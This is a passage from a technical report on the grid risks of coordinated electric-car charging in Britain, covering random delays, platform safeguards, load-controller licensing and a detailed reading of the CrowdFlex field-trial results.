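A random delay also does little to protect a street transformer. If all ten cars on the example street choose slot 2, the eighth car starts after about seven minutes on average and takes the load past 80 kW. The transformer then stays overloaded for most of the hour.

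The regulations allow exceptions to the delay if the driver cancels it, the platform has already applied an equivalent one, or the charger is providing a fast response service to the grid. The last exception makes sense because a charger that waits ten minutes can't help with a fall in frequency that takes seconds.

In December 2025 the UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on replacement rules, reported that some companies had read the first exception as permission to let users turn off the delay permanently. The draft rules would limit each override to one charging session.

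Under the same draft, a charger would also skip its delay whenever it is following instructions from a load controller, a company that controls charging remotely. This avoids adding one delay to another, but it removes the protection at the charger when one platform commands all 200,000 chargers. The platform would have to spread the load itself, and a fault in the platform could disable that spreading too. The load controller could also adjust the length of the delay.

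A short minimum delay that no remote command could remove would keep some of the protection. Even a one-minute delay would turn the 1.4 GW jump into a ramp of 23 MW per second. Chargers contracted for fast response would need an exemption.

### Harm that has happened and harm in models

Britain has already seen many small devices fail together. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. A large wind farm and a gas power station lost output, and about 500 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection settings reacted to the disturbance. The total loss reached almost 1.9 GW, while the system operator had prepared for about 1 GW. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about a million customers. The small generators had many owners and no common platform, but similar settings made them disconnect together.

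A faulty update can spread even faster. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. A charger that couldn't restart after an update might also need a visit from an engineer.

Security researchers have found serious flaws in energy devices on sale to the public. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three large makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Contestants at the Pwn2Own Automotive hacking competition have taken control of several commercial car chargers under test conditions. To disturb a national grid, an attacker would also need to control enough active devices at the same moment, and estimates of that harm come from models.

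The evidence for accidental synchronisation is stronger, since the real cars that Samende and colleagues studied bunched their charging around 01:00 without any intruder or fault.

### Safeguards from the charger outwards

The most dependable limits are set in the charger, where nobody can change them remotely. They should include a maximum power, a minimum random delay and, for a car that can send power back to the grid, a battery level below which it won't discharge. An intruder who gained control of the platform could still schedule charging for expensive hours, but couldn't empty the batteries or shift the whole load in one second.

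Each charger also needs a plan for losing contact with the platform. If every charger started immediately, an internet failure at 18:00 would add a large load to the evening peak, but if they all stayed paused, drivers would wake up to uncharged cars. Chargers can avoid both problems by continuing with their existing schedule, provided it already covers the whole night. A platform should therefore send "charge from 02:00 to 05:00" rather than "pause until further notice".

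The UK Government's proposals are similar. A device would carry on as before when communications fail and when they return. A power cut needs different treatment, because all the cars that missed their charging may start drawing power as soon as supply returns. A charger under a flexibility contract would cancel its old schedule, wait for new instructions and randomise any load that continued in the meantime. A charger without such a contract would also resume after a random delay.

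If the internet stayed down after power returned, the random delay would again make the rise in demand more gradual without removing the peak. If 50,000 chargers resumed at 7 kW, they would add 350 MW within ten minutes. The recommendations exempt drivers who switch their chargers on by hand, on the grounds that this poses no herding risk. That is reasonable unless an app prompts them all to do so at the same time.

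The platform should limit how quickly its total load can change. At 1 MW per second, a mistaken command to start all 200,000 chargers would take 23 minutes to carry out, which gives staff a chance to stop it. Separate software should enforce this limit, so that an error in the scheduler doesn't also disable the check. If the platform sells 50 MW of fast response, about 7,100 active chargers can deliver it while the rest stay within the slower limit. An intruder with full control of the platform could remove that limit, so the chargers still need limits of their own.

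Updates should reach a small, random group of chargers first:

| Stage | Chargers updated | Largest load at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 14 MW |
| 10% | 20,000 | 140 MW |
| All | 200,000 | 1.4 GW |

Trying new software on a random group of chargers across the country is safer than trying it in a single town, where even 14 MW could overload local equipment. Each stage should last at least one full night, so the software has to start charging, finish and report back. Engineers should test how it behaves when it loses contact. Chargers should keep the previous version so they can return to it if the new one fails. An urgent security fix may justify shorter stages, because every day of testing leaves the other chargers exposed.

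Capping the load under one controller limits the damage when the other protections fail. The platform could divide its chargers into five groups of 280 MW, each with its own credentials and update dates. Someone who stole one set of credentials would then reach only a fifth of the load. But a wrong price could still move all 1.4 GW if the five groups used the same price feed. Similarly, five aggregators with 280 MW each provide little separation if they all rent the same scheduling software.

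People also need a way to intervene in an emergency. Freezing the platform is a better first step than switching off every charger, which could cause the sudden change in load that the intervention is meant to prevent. A freeze cancels waiting commands and leaves each charger doing what it is doing, and operators can then change the load gradually. If the freeze would leave a transformer overloaded, the local operator needs a way to reduce the load on that transformer alone. Drivers also need their own override, which the 2021 regulations guarantee unless using it could endanger somebody.

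Finally, the platform and the chargers should keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what happened. A useful entry records the command, who sent it, when it arrived, the software version, the delay applied and the charger's power afterwards. The 2021 regulations require chargers to measure power every second and to be able to send the readings over a network. Those readings would show that 200,000 cars started together, but not which command or price caused this. Investigators also need a copy of the logs outside the platform, where a fault or an intruder can't erase it.

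### What the charger rules leave out

The 2021 regulations cover chargers for private use at home or at work, according to the UK Government's *Regulations*, its guidance for sellers. They don't cover public chargers or require owners to replace older private ones. They allow non-systematic errors of up to 10% in a charger's measurements, which is accurate enough to detect many chargers starting at once but not for some flexibility payments. The draft replacement regulations would require more accurate meters from 31 December 2027.

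The regulations also require most new chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which they define as 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00. Owners can change or remove these hours. If many manufacturers chose 22:00 as the starting time, the rule itself would cause many cars to start charging at about the same time, and the ten-minute delay would only make the rise in demand more gradual.

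On security, the 2021 regulations require a charger to check for updates. If it detects an unauthorised change to its software, it must notify the owner and must not use the network for anything else. The draft would replace these provisions with ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices, and apply it to home batteries and electric heating too. The UK Government describes the differences as minor, but under the standard a device "should" check for updates, so whether the check stays compulsory depends on how the final law adopts the standard.

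The recommendations on power cuts and lost communications are weaker still. The government proposed them as voluntary guidance, with binding rules to follow from 2029. Until then, if a charger loses communications, the 2021 regulations require only that it can still charge.

### Who needs a licence to control charging

Product rules apply to one charger at a time. To regulate companies that control many chargers, Britain plans a load control licence, described in the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). The licence would cover companies that create signals to control a device's load, change those signals to alter their effect, or contract with customers for this control. DESNZ intends applications to open in March 2027 and the licence to become compulsory in March 2028, subject to Parliament. In its 2025 roadmap,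 DESNZ had promised the new cyber security standards by 2027.

| Activity | Load controller licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Telling a charger to stop until midnight | Yes |
| Telling a charger to stay below 5 kW from 17:00 to 19:00 | Yes |
| Changing the time or power in either message on its way | Yes |
| Sending prices, weather or carbon data without telling the charger how to respond | No |
| Optimising a device from its manufacturer's cloud, only for the customer's benefit | No, under a proposed exemption |
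| Sending a firmware update that doesn't configure or change the load control response | No |

The government narrowed the scope of the licence after companies objected that it would cover ordinary device optimisation. Some warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid the burden. That concern is fair, but the exemption depends on why a company controls devices rather than how much load it controls. If 200,000 chargers start by mistake, the jump in demand is the same whether a manufacturer's cloud or an aggregator started them. A company that only publishes prices also needs no licence, although a wrong price can make as many cars start charging at once as a wrong command. One respondent asked the government to include software and firmware updates, but routine updates remain outside the scope.

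Licensed load controllers will have to meet cyber security standards that depend on their size. The UK Government's earlier *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* response (April 2025) set the threshold at 300 MW, equivalent to about 43,000 chargers running at 7 kW. Controllers below the threshold will have to meet the conditions in their licence. The government intends to bring those at or above it under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, which apply to operators of essential services. The threshold doesn't cap the load a company can control. It also applies to each company separately, so five companies just below it could together control almost 1.5 GW.

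Newly licensed companies in the lower tier will have 18 months from March 2028, until September 2029, to show that they meet the cyber standard, and Ofgem can extend that period. Some companies had argued for 24 months because they depend on outside suppliers or older systems. Yet in the consultation on appliances, the government had ruled out a start later than the beginning of 2028 because it expected cyber risks to rise significantly by then.

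DESNZ also reports that if Ofgem doesn't decide on an application within the transition period, the applicant will receive its licence automatically. This keeps a regulatory backlog from shutting down a working service, but it means a licence won't prove that Ofgem has finished checking the company.

The load control check is the licence condition closest to the safeguards above. It requires controllers to consider how their instructions might affect devices and the wider grid, use trusted and validated data, and look for irregularities. A platform could meet part of this requirement by comparing a new price with recent ones and calculating the total change in load before sending any commands. Of the 25 organisations that responded to this proposal, 14 agreed and six disagreed, mostly because they found its wording too broad. The government replied that it expects reasonable steps against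 foreseeable risks, and promised guidance.

Neither the government's response nor the condition it describes gives a maximum ramp rate in megawatts per second. Controllers will have to join the industry's technical codes for transmission and distribution, but the code bodies have not yet decided which requirements will apply to them. Those codes would be the natural place for a common ramp limit, because several platforms that are safe on their own can still raise or lower demand at the same time.

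### European and American rules

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The provider must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

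Software that cuts charging to protect a transformer could count as a safety component under the Act. A scheduler that only minimises bills is harder to classify, because the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure. An app that recommends a charging station to drivers probably doesn't manage road traffic in the Act's sense, even if its advice causes congestion. A fixed rule or conventional optimiser may not count as AI, although it can control as many chargers as a learned system.

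American guidance is broader in places but mostly voluntary. In 2023 the standards institute NIST published a cyber security profile for very fast charging that covers cars, chargers, cloud services and the connection to the grid. It does not focus on home charging. In December 2025 the cyber security agency CISA and its partners published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment, including human oversight and safe ways to fail. Neither document requires a random delay at the charger or caps the load that one company can control.

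## Running a field trial and reading its results

Licences and charger rules can make a platform safer, but a designer needs a trial with real customers to learn whether a charging scheme will change what drivers and cars do. The trial has to be set up so that the designer can trace its results to a cause.

### Three causes behind one meter reading

Suppose a company pays drivers to plug in more often, and its software moves their charging into hours when the grid has surplus power. During one such event, their cars draw 0.7 kW each on average. Some of that load would have occurred anyway, because a few cars always charge at that hour. Some comes from the software moving the charging of cars that would have been plugged in anyway. The rest comes from the payment, which led drivers to plug in more cars whose charging the software could move.

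Three groups of customers can separate these causes. The figures are for customers of the British supplier OVO in summer 2025.

| Group | Does the software respond to events? | Paid to plug in? | Average demand in turn-up events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | No | No | 0.412 kW |
| Controlled | Yes | No | 0.569 kW |
| Controlled and paid | Yes | Yes | 0.699 kW |

The effect of automation is the second figure minus the first, 0.157 kW per car. The effect of payment is the third minus the second, 0.130 kW per car. Without the second group, an analyst would have attributed the whole 0.287 kW to payment, more than twice its real effect.

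The group left alone also replaces the baseline, and its members have nothing to gain from inflating their use.

These subtractions are valid only if the groups would otherwise have behaved alike. Assigning customers at random makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Matching, in which analysts pick customers with similar recorded traits, balances only the traits they matched on.

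### CrowdFlex in summer 2025

The OVO figures come from CrowdFlex, a project led by NESO and funded through Ofgem's Strategic Innovation Fund. NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) covers 60 events between 7 July and 28 September 2025, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. Forty were requests to increase demand (turn-up), mostly around midday or overnight, and 20 were requests to reduce it (turn-down), in the morning and evening peaks.

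The trial ended with 33,060 participants: 10,591 with OVO and 22,469 with Ohme, a company that makes and controls home chargers. About 9,300 of the participants were in the two unpaid groups, so about 23,750 drivers could earn a payment.

OVO's software was an optimiser that had four hours' notice of each event and rescheduled charging around it, within each driver's "ready-by" time. Ohme's software carried out NESO's instructions without rescheduling charging in the hours before or after. Neither company used a learned controller or a language model. The control group kept its normal smart charging, including OVO's usual response to wholesale prices, so the trial measured what the events added to normal smart charging.

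Drivers earned £1 for plugging in three times in a week, £2 for four times and £3 for five or more. Each session had to last at least six hours. Some Ohme customers could earn £3 for three or four sessions and £4 for five. Others received prompts about their app settings, and one OVO group could earn a further £1, up to twice a week, for accepting a later ready-by time.

| Effect | OVO | Ohme |
|---|---|---|
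| Payment, on weekly plug-in sessions | +23% to +25% | +32% to +37% |
| Automation, on demand in turn-up events | +37% | +10% |
| Payment, on top of automation | +20% to +21% | +29% to +36% |
| Automation, on demand in turn-down events | −24% | −48% |
| Payment, on top of automation | −8% to 0%, not significant | −12% to +14%, not significant |

In turn-down events, a negative number is the desired result. The report's summary table gives two of Ohme's estimates the wrong sign. One is printed as −14.14%, which falls outside its own interval of −2.95% to +31.22%. The appendix gives the correct values, +14.14% and +2.56%, and NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025), which summarises the whole programme, uses the corrected range.

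Ohme's higher payments produced no significant increase in plugging in or in turn-up. OVO's prompts persuaded drivers to set deadlines 45 to 60 minutes later on average, but this added no significant flexibility. Only about a quarter of drivers made the requested change, although 73% of respondents to an earlier OVO survey had said they would accept a delay of at least an hour.

The effect of payment depended heavily on the hour of the event. Between 23:00 and 03:00, payment added 0.22 kW per OVO car. Between 11:00 and 15:00 it added only 0.03 kW, because most cars were out and those at home were rarely charging. Ohme found no significant gain at midday. A system operator that wants cars to use surplus solar power on a summer afternoon should plan on the midday figure.

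### Why payment did not improve turn-down

OVO already avoids charging when wholesale prices are high, and most turn-down events fell at those times, so there was little charging left to turn down. Cars that were left alone drew only 0.158 kW on average during these events, and automation cut that to 0.121 kW. If payment had eliminated all of the remaining demand, 10,000 cars would have reduced demand by another 1.2 MW.

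A parked car is also better at increasing demand on request than at reducing it. Suppose a car needs 10 kWh and stays plugged in for 15 hours. If the software delays charging, the car can be ready to add 7 kW for most of the session. It can offer a reduction only while it is charging, and to do that for all 15 hours it would have to spread out the 10 kWh, leaving only about 0.7 kW to cut at any time.

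Plugging in more may have worked against turn-down. Paid drivers used 7% to 9% more electricity at their home chargers with OVO and 14% to 15% more with Ohme. Some of the increase was probably charging they would otherwise have done at work or at a public station. NESO suggests that this extra demand may have cancelled out a real reduction during events.

A result that is not significant may still reflect a real effect that the trial was too small to detect. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between groups. For turn-down at OVO, the standard error was about 0.006 kW, so the trial could reliably detect a change of at least 0.017 kW, or 14%. The largest measured improvement was 8%, and reliably detecting an effect that small would have taken nearly three times as many customers.

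### What the winter trial mixed together

CrowdFlex's earlier trial ran through the winter of 2024–25 with 16,610 participants. It compared escalating weekly payments with a flat £8 a month. NESO counts 375 events in the winter report but 356 in the programme summary.

| Effect of escalating payments plus automation | OVO | Ohme |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly plug-in hours | +26% | +19% |
| Demand in turn-up events | +52% | +17% |
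| Demand in turn-down events | −39% | −18% |

Flat payments gave similar results, but escalating ones cost less per kWh of flexibility, since a driver who hardly ever plugged in earned nothing.

The winter result in the last row does not show on its own whether paying drivers improves turn-down. The software did not adjust charging for the trial's only control group during events, so the result combines the effects of payment and automation. In summer, a comparison with drivers whose charging was automated but who were not paid showed that nearly all the turn-down came from automation. The same may have been true in winter, though colder weather and different event times could have changed the split.

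### Groups that did not quite match

The summer design was better than the winter one, but it was only partly randomized. Drivers who signed up were randomly assigned to the different paid groups. For the two unpaid groups, the companies took customers who had not signed up, matched them to the volunteers and split them at random. The estimate of automation's effect therefore compares two randomly assigned groups, but the estimate of payment's effect compares volunteers with similar customers who had not signed up.

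At OVO the groups differed in how many chargers were idle. In a typical week, 23% of the matched customers' chargers were inactive, compared with 17% of the paid customers'. Not being paid may have caused some of this idleness, so instead of deleting those accounts, the analysts adjusted for chargers that had been idle before the trial. Payment added between 0.49 and 0.59 sessions a week, depending on how they treated missing records, so the finding holds whichever method is used.

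Ohme's trial had worse problems. Its two unpaid groups each began with 2,500 customers, but the analysts had to cut them to 1,028 and 1,059 because of unmatched or inconsistent consumption data. Even then, these customers had later ready-by times and higher charge targets than the paid drivers before any prompts went out. The paid groups also differed from one another. Ohme failed to control its "controlled" group during the first 12 events, so the analysts had to discard those events. NESO warns against treating the differences in results between Ohme's groups as strictly causal, and the OVO results deserve more weight.

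Even well-allocated groups can stop being comparable if one loses more people than another. OVO's paid groups shrank by 22% and its unpaid groups by 19%, a reassuringly small difference. Most of those who left had changed supplier or dropped the smart-charging add-on. Ohme's paid groups lost 8% and its unpaid groups lost one customer.

During OVO's trial, a fault in its system removed the add-on from 725 paid customers in late August, so they missed the last month of events and payments. If OVO's totals include them, they make up about two fifths of the paid drivers it lost. The analysts found the losses evenly spread across groups and unrelated to charging habits, so the fault probably didn't bias the results. But an operator counting on those cars in September would have had to do without them.

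### What a kilowatt-hour cost

Drivers earned money for plugging in, whether or not an event followed. The cost of the extra turn-up is therefore

total payments / (cars × extra kW per car × hours of events).

For OVO's simplest payment, that is £29,781 / (2,404 × 0.120 × 44), or £2.35 per kWh. Doubling the number of event hours would halve this figure, as long as drivers kept responding the same way.

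| | Cost per kWh that payment added | Cost per kWh including automation |
|---|---|---|
| OVO, escalating payment | £2.35 | £1.03 |
| OVO, with payment for later deadlines | £2.96 | £1.26 |
| Ohme, standard payment | £1.60 to £1.81 | £1.27 to £1.37 |
| Ohme, higher payment | £2.53 to £2.92 | £2.02 to £2.21 |

The second column makes the payments look more cost-effective than they are, because it divides them by all the turn-up, including the part the software would have delivered without paying drivers. Someone deciding whether to introduce payments should use the first column. Neither column includes the cost of software, recruitment or staff.

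NESO puts the equivalent winter figure at around £0.67 and attributes the difference to more frequent events. The winter figure includes the effect of the software as well as the payment, because there was no group that was controlled by the software but unpaid. Its nearest summer equivalent is therefore £1.03 rather than £2.35.

Ohme may have overstated its costs, because its calculation leaves out the discarded early events but the payments appear to cover the whole trial. If drivers responded equally well in those events, counting all 44 hours of turn-up would lower the figure from £1.81 to about £1.31.

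### Checking a baseline against a control group

A control group also lets researchers test the baselines that ordinary flexibility markets rely on. One baseline in the British settlement rules, P376, is calculated from the customer's electricity use on recent days. For OVO's paid drivers, it overstated turn-up by 8% to 13% and understated turn-down by 9% to 19%, probably because it underestimated their normal summer use.

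The errors were much larger for households. Alongside the car trials, CrowdFlex paid 107,000 OVO customers to shift their general electricity use, including appliances and cars. The winter part alone involved about 55,000 customers and 76 events, according to NESO's *CrowdFlex publishes latest results and insights from large-scale domestic flexibility trials*. In the last summer, the project calculated each household's response separately, paid only those who had opted in to an event, and deducted nothing from people whose use moved in the wrong direction. The resulting estimate of turn-up (increased electricity use) was 48% higher than the estimate from the control group, according to NESO's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund CrowdFlex Closure Report* (2026). Applying the same baseline to everyone's combined demand reduced the excess to 5%.

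The delivery depot's baseline had the same one-sided error. An operator can keep paying each household an amount it finds fair and still settle with the supplier on the total.

### NESO's conclusions in 2026

NESO closed the project in April 2026. It concluded that automated charging delivers flexibility, that simple escalating payments work best, and that more generous or complicated ones add little. In the household trials as well, participants responded more strongly to requests to increase their electricity use than to requests to reduce it. Of those surveyed, 80% said they shifted their use by hand, and participants with automation shifted about 30% more electricity.

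In NESO's *CrowdFlex innovation project announces final domestic flexibility trial results*, 64% of respondents from the car trials reported plugging in more than before, and 73% said taking part had become a habit. These answers fit the charger data, but they come from people who chose to answer a survey. NESO sent the summer questionnaire to more than 19,000 drivers and counted 6,923 respondents.

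The project had cost £16.2 million by the time of the closure report, with some invoices still to come, against a budget of £22.6 million. Octopus Energy, which would have broadened the range of customers, withdrew, and NESO could not find a replacement supplier.

The projected benefits depend mainly on two statistical models built from the trial data. They predict how much flexibility households can offer and how much they will actually deliver, and they are more accurate than a naive forecast. The closure report gives two NESO estimates of the models' net benefit after ten years, £337.7 million in the executive summary and £218.2 million in the detailed section. Both assume that NESO brings the models into daily use, with 2028 as the start date in the central estimate.

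### Claims that are larger than the measurements

Ohme describes CrowdFlex's results more favourably than NESO does. The company says that plug-in rates rose by 40% and that it flexed "almost 150MW" with up to 20,000 customers in a trial (Transport + Energy, 2026). The 40% figure is close to the best result in the summer data, a 41% rise in plug-in hours for one of the four paid groups.

The second claim, of 150 MW, is hard to reconcile with the measurements. Twenty thousand home chargers would draw 148 MW if they all ran at 7.4 kW at once. In the summer turn-up events, Ohme's best-performing group averaged 0.65 kW per customer. At that rate, 20,000 customers would draw 13 MW, compared with almost 9 MW if left alone, so the increase would be about 4 MW. The 150 MW is probably the total capacity of the enrolled chargers, not the change in demand.

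OctoFlexBW, a German pilot by the transmission operator TransnetBW and Octopus Energy, took about 700 electric cars through the full redispatch process. It obtained about 2 MWh of flexibility a day, or 2.9 kWh per car. The pilot is evidence that a transmission operator can include small devices in a process designed for power stations.

Scaling the pilot up to a million cars gives about 2.9 GWh a day, but this is an extrapolation that assumes the other 999,300 drivers would behave like the first 700 and that their cars would be where the operator needs them. If a car is on the wrong side of a congested line, its response makes the congestion worse. Seven hundred cars are also too few to move prices or create a new peak. A fleet of a million could do both, and could also be used for increase-decrease gaming.

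BluWave-ai, a Canadian company that sells AI software for managing electric cars, has promoted results from its work in Ontario, but these are the company's own claims. To judge them, a buyer would need to know how similar drivers charged without the software, how many drivers dropped out, and whether a learned model chose the charging times or only supplied a forecast to an optimiser.

The Australian energy retailers AGL and Origin ran smart-charging trials in the early 2020s with support from ARENA, the country's renewable energy agency. At the time, the field's main task was to get a retailer's software to control chargers in ordinary homes. The trials involved hundreds of cars, too few to detect effects as small as those in CrowdFlex.

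| Pilot | Size | Software | Comparison | Result | Run or funded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdFlex, winter 2024–25 | 16,610 customers | Automated dispatch by OVO and Ohme | One unpaid group, left alone | Strong turn-up and turn-down, with payment and automation combined | Ofgem's innovation fund |
| CrowdFlex, summer 2025, OVO | 10,591 customers | Optimiser | Two matched unpaid groups | Payment raised turn-up by 20–21%, with no clear gain in turn-down | Ofgem's innovation fund |
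| CrowdFlex, summer 2025, Ohme | 22,469 customers | Direct execution of NESO's instructions | Two unpaid groups, imperfectly matched | Payment raised turn-up by 29–36%, with no clear gain in turn-down | Ofgem's innovation fund |
| OctoFlexBW | About 700 cars | Octopus Energy's charging platform | No control group in the headline figure | About 2 MWh a day | TransnetBW and Octopus Energy |
| BluWave-ai, Ontario | – | Sold as AI | – | Company claims only | – |
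| AGL and Origin | Hundreds of cars | Remote control of home chargers | – | Early experience of retailer control | ARENA and the retailers |
| Shift | Over 2,500 households | Suppliers' and aggregators' schedulers | Products with and without continuing incentives | 79% less charging in the evening peak, and a new peak overnight | UK Power Networks |
| SSEN's capacity limits | 165 homes | Suppliers' and aggregators' schedulers | The same homes between live periods | Retail tariffs outweighed the local signals | SSEN and partners |

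### What the trials left untested

CrowdFlex gave its drivers little reason to cheat. They earned money for plugging in, so there was no baseline to inflate, and OVO's drivers on the simplest payment earned only about £12 on average over the summer. The most obvious way to cheat was to plug in a car that was already full. Ohme checked for this indirectly and found that paid drivers plugged in with batteries 52% to 53% full, slightly emptier than those of the controlled but unpaid group. This is reassuring about drivers when the payments are this small, but it is not evidence of how a company whose software bids for large contracts would behave.

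OVO and Ohme ran separate trials with customers scattered across the country, so the results also don't show what happens when two competing companies' software controls charging on the same transformer. The local network operators received results only for large areas, which were too coarse to show the effect on their equipment, and privacy rules kept them from seeing where individual customers lived. NESO reports that the volumes were too small to distort markets, which also means the trial can't show what would happen with a high share of electric cars.

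The events were varied and occasional. NESO acknowledges that the trials did not include a regular series, such as turn-down from 17:00 to 18:00 every day for a week. Relieving an overloaded local transformer requires this kind of regular turn-down.

CrowdFlex did not simulate an attack on either platform, and it did not let an autonomous learned controller or language-model agent operate a charger. The two statistical models only made forecasts. OVO had planned to try a skill for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, but technical limits kept it out of the live trial.

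Testing for new local peaks requires a different design, in which the trial allocates whole feeders at random instead of individual customers. Some feeders would have one company's software, some two competing companies', and some none. This needs more cars, because neighbours share weather, school holidays and power cuts. With m cars on each feeder and a correlation of ρ between their responses, the required number grows by the factor

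1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each feeder has twenty cars and the correlation between outcomes for cars on the same feeder is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, so a trial that assigns whole feeders needs almost twice as many cars as one that assigns drivers individually.

A learned controller or language-model agent can begin the trial without controlling any cars. It receives the live data and records the commands it would have sent, while the existing optimiser stays in control. Engineers can then count the missed deadlines and overloads those commands would have caused. This test can't show how drivers or rival software would have reacted to the commands, so in the next stage the agent has to control a few real chargers, with the chargers themselves enforcing the limits on power and discharge.
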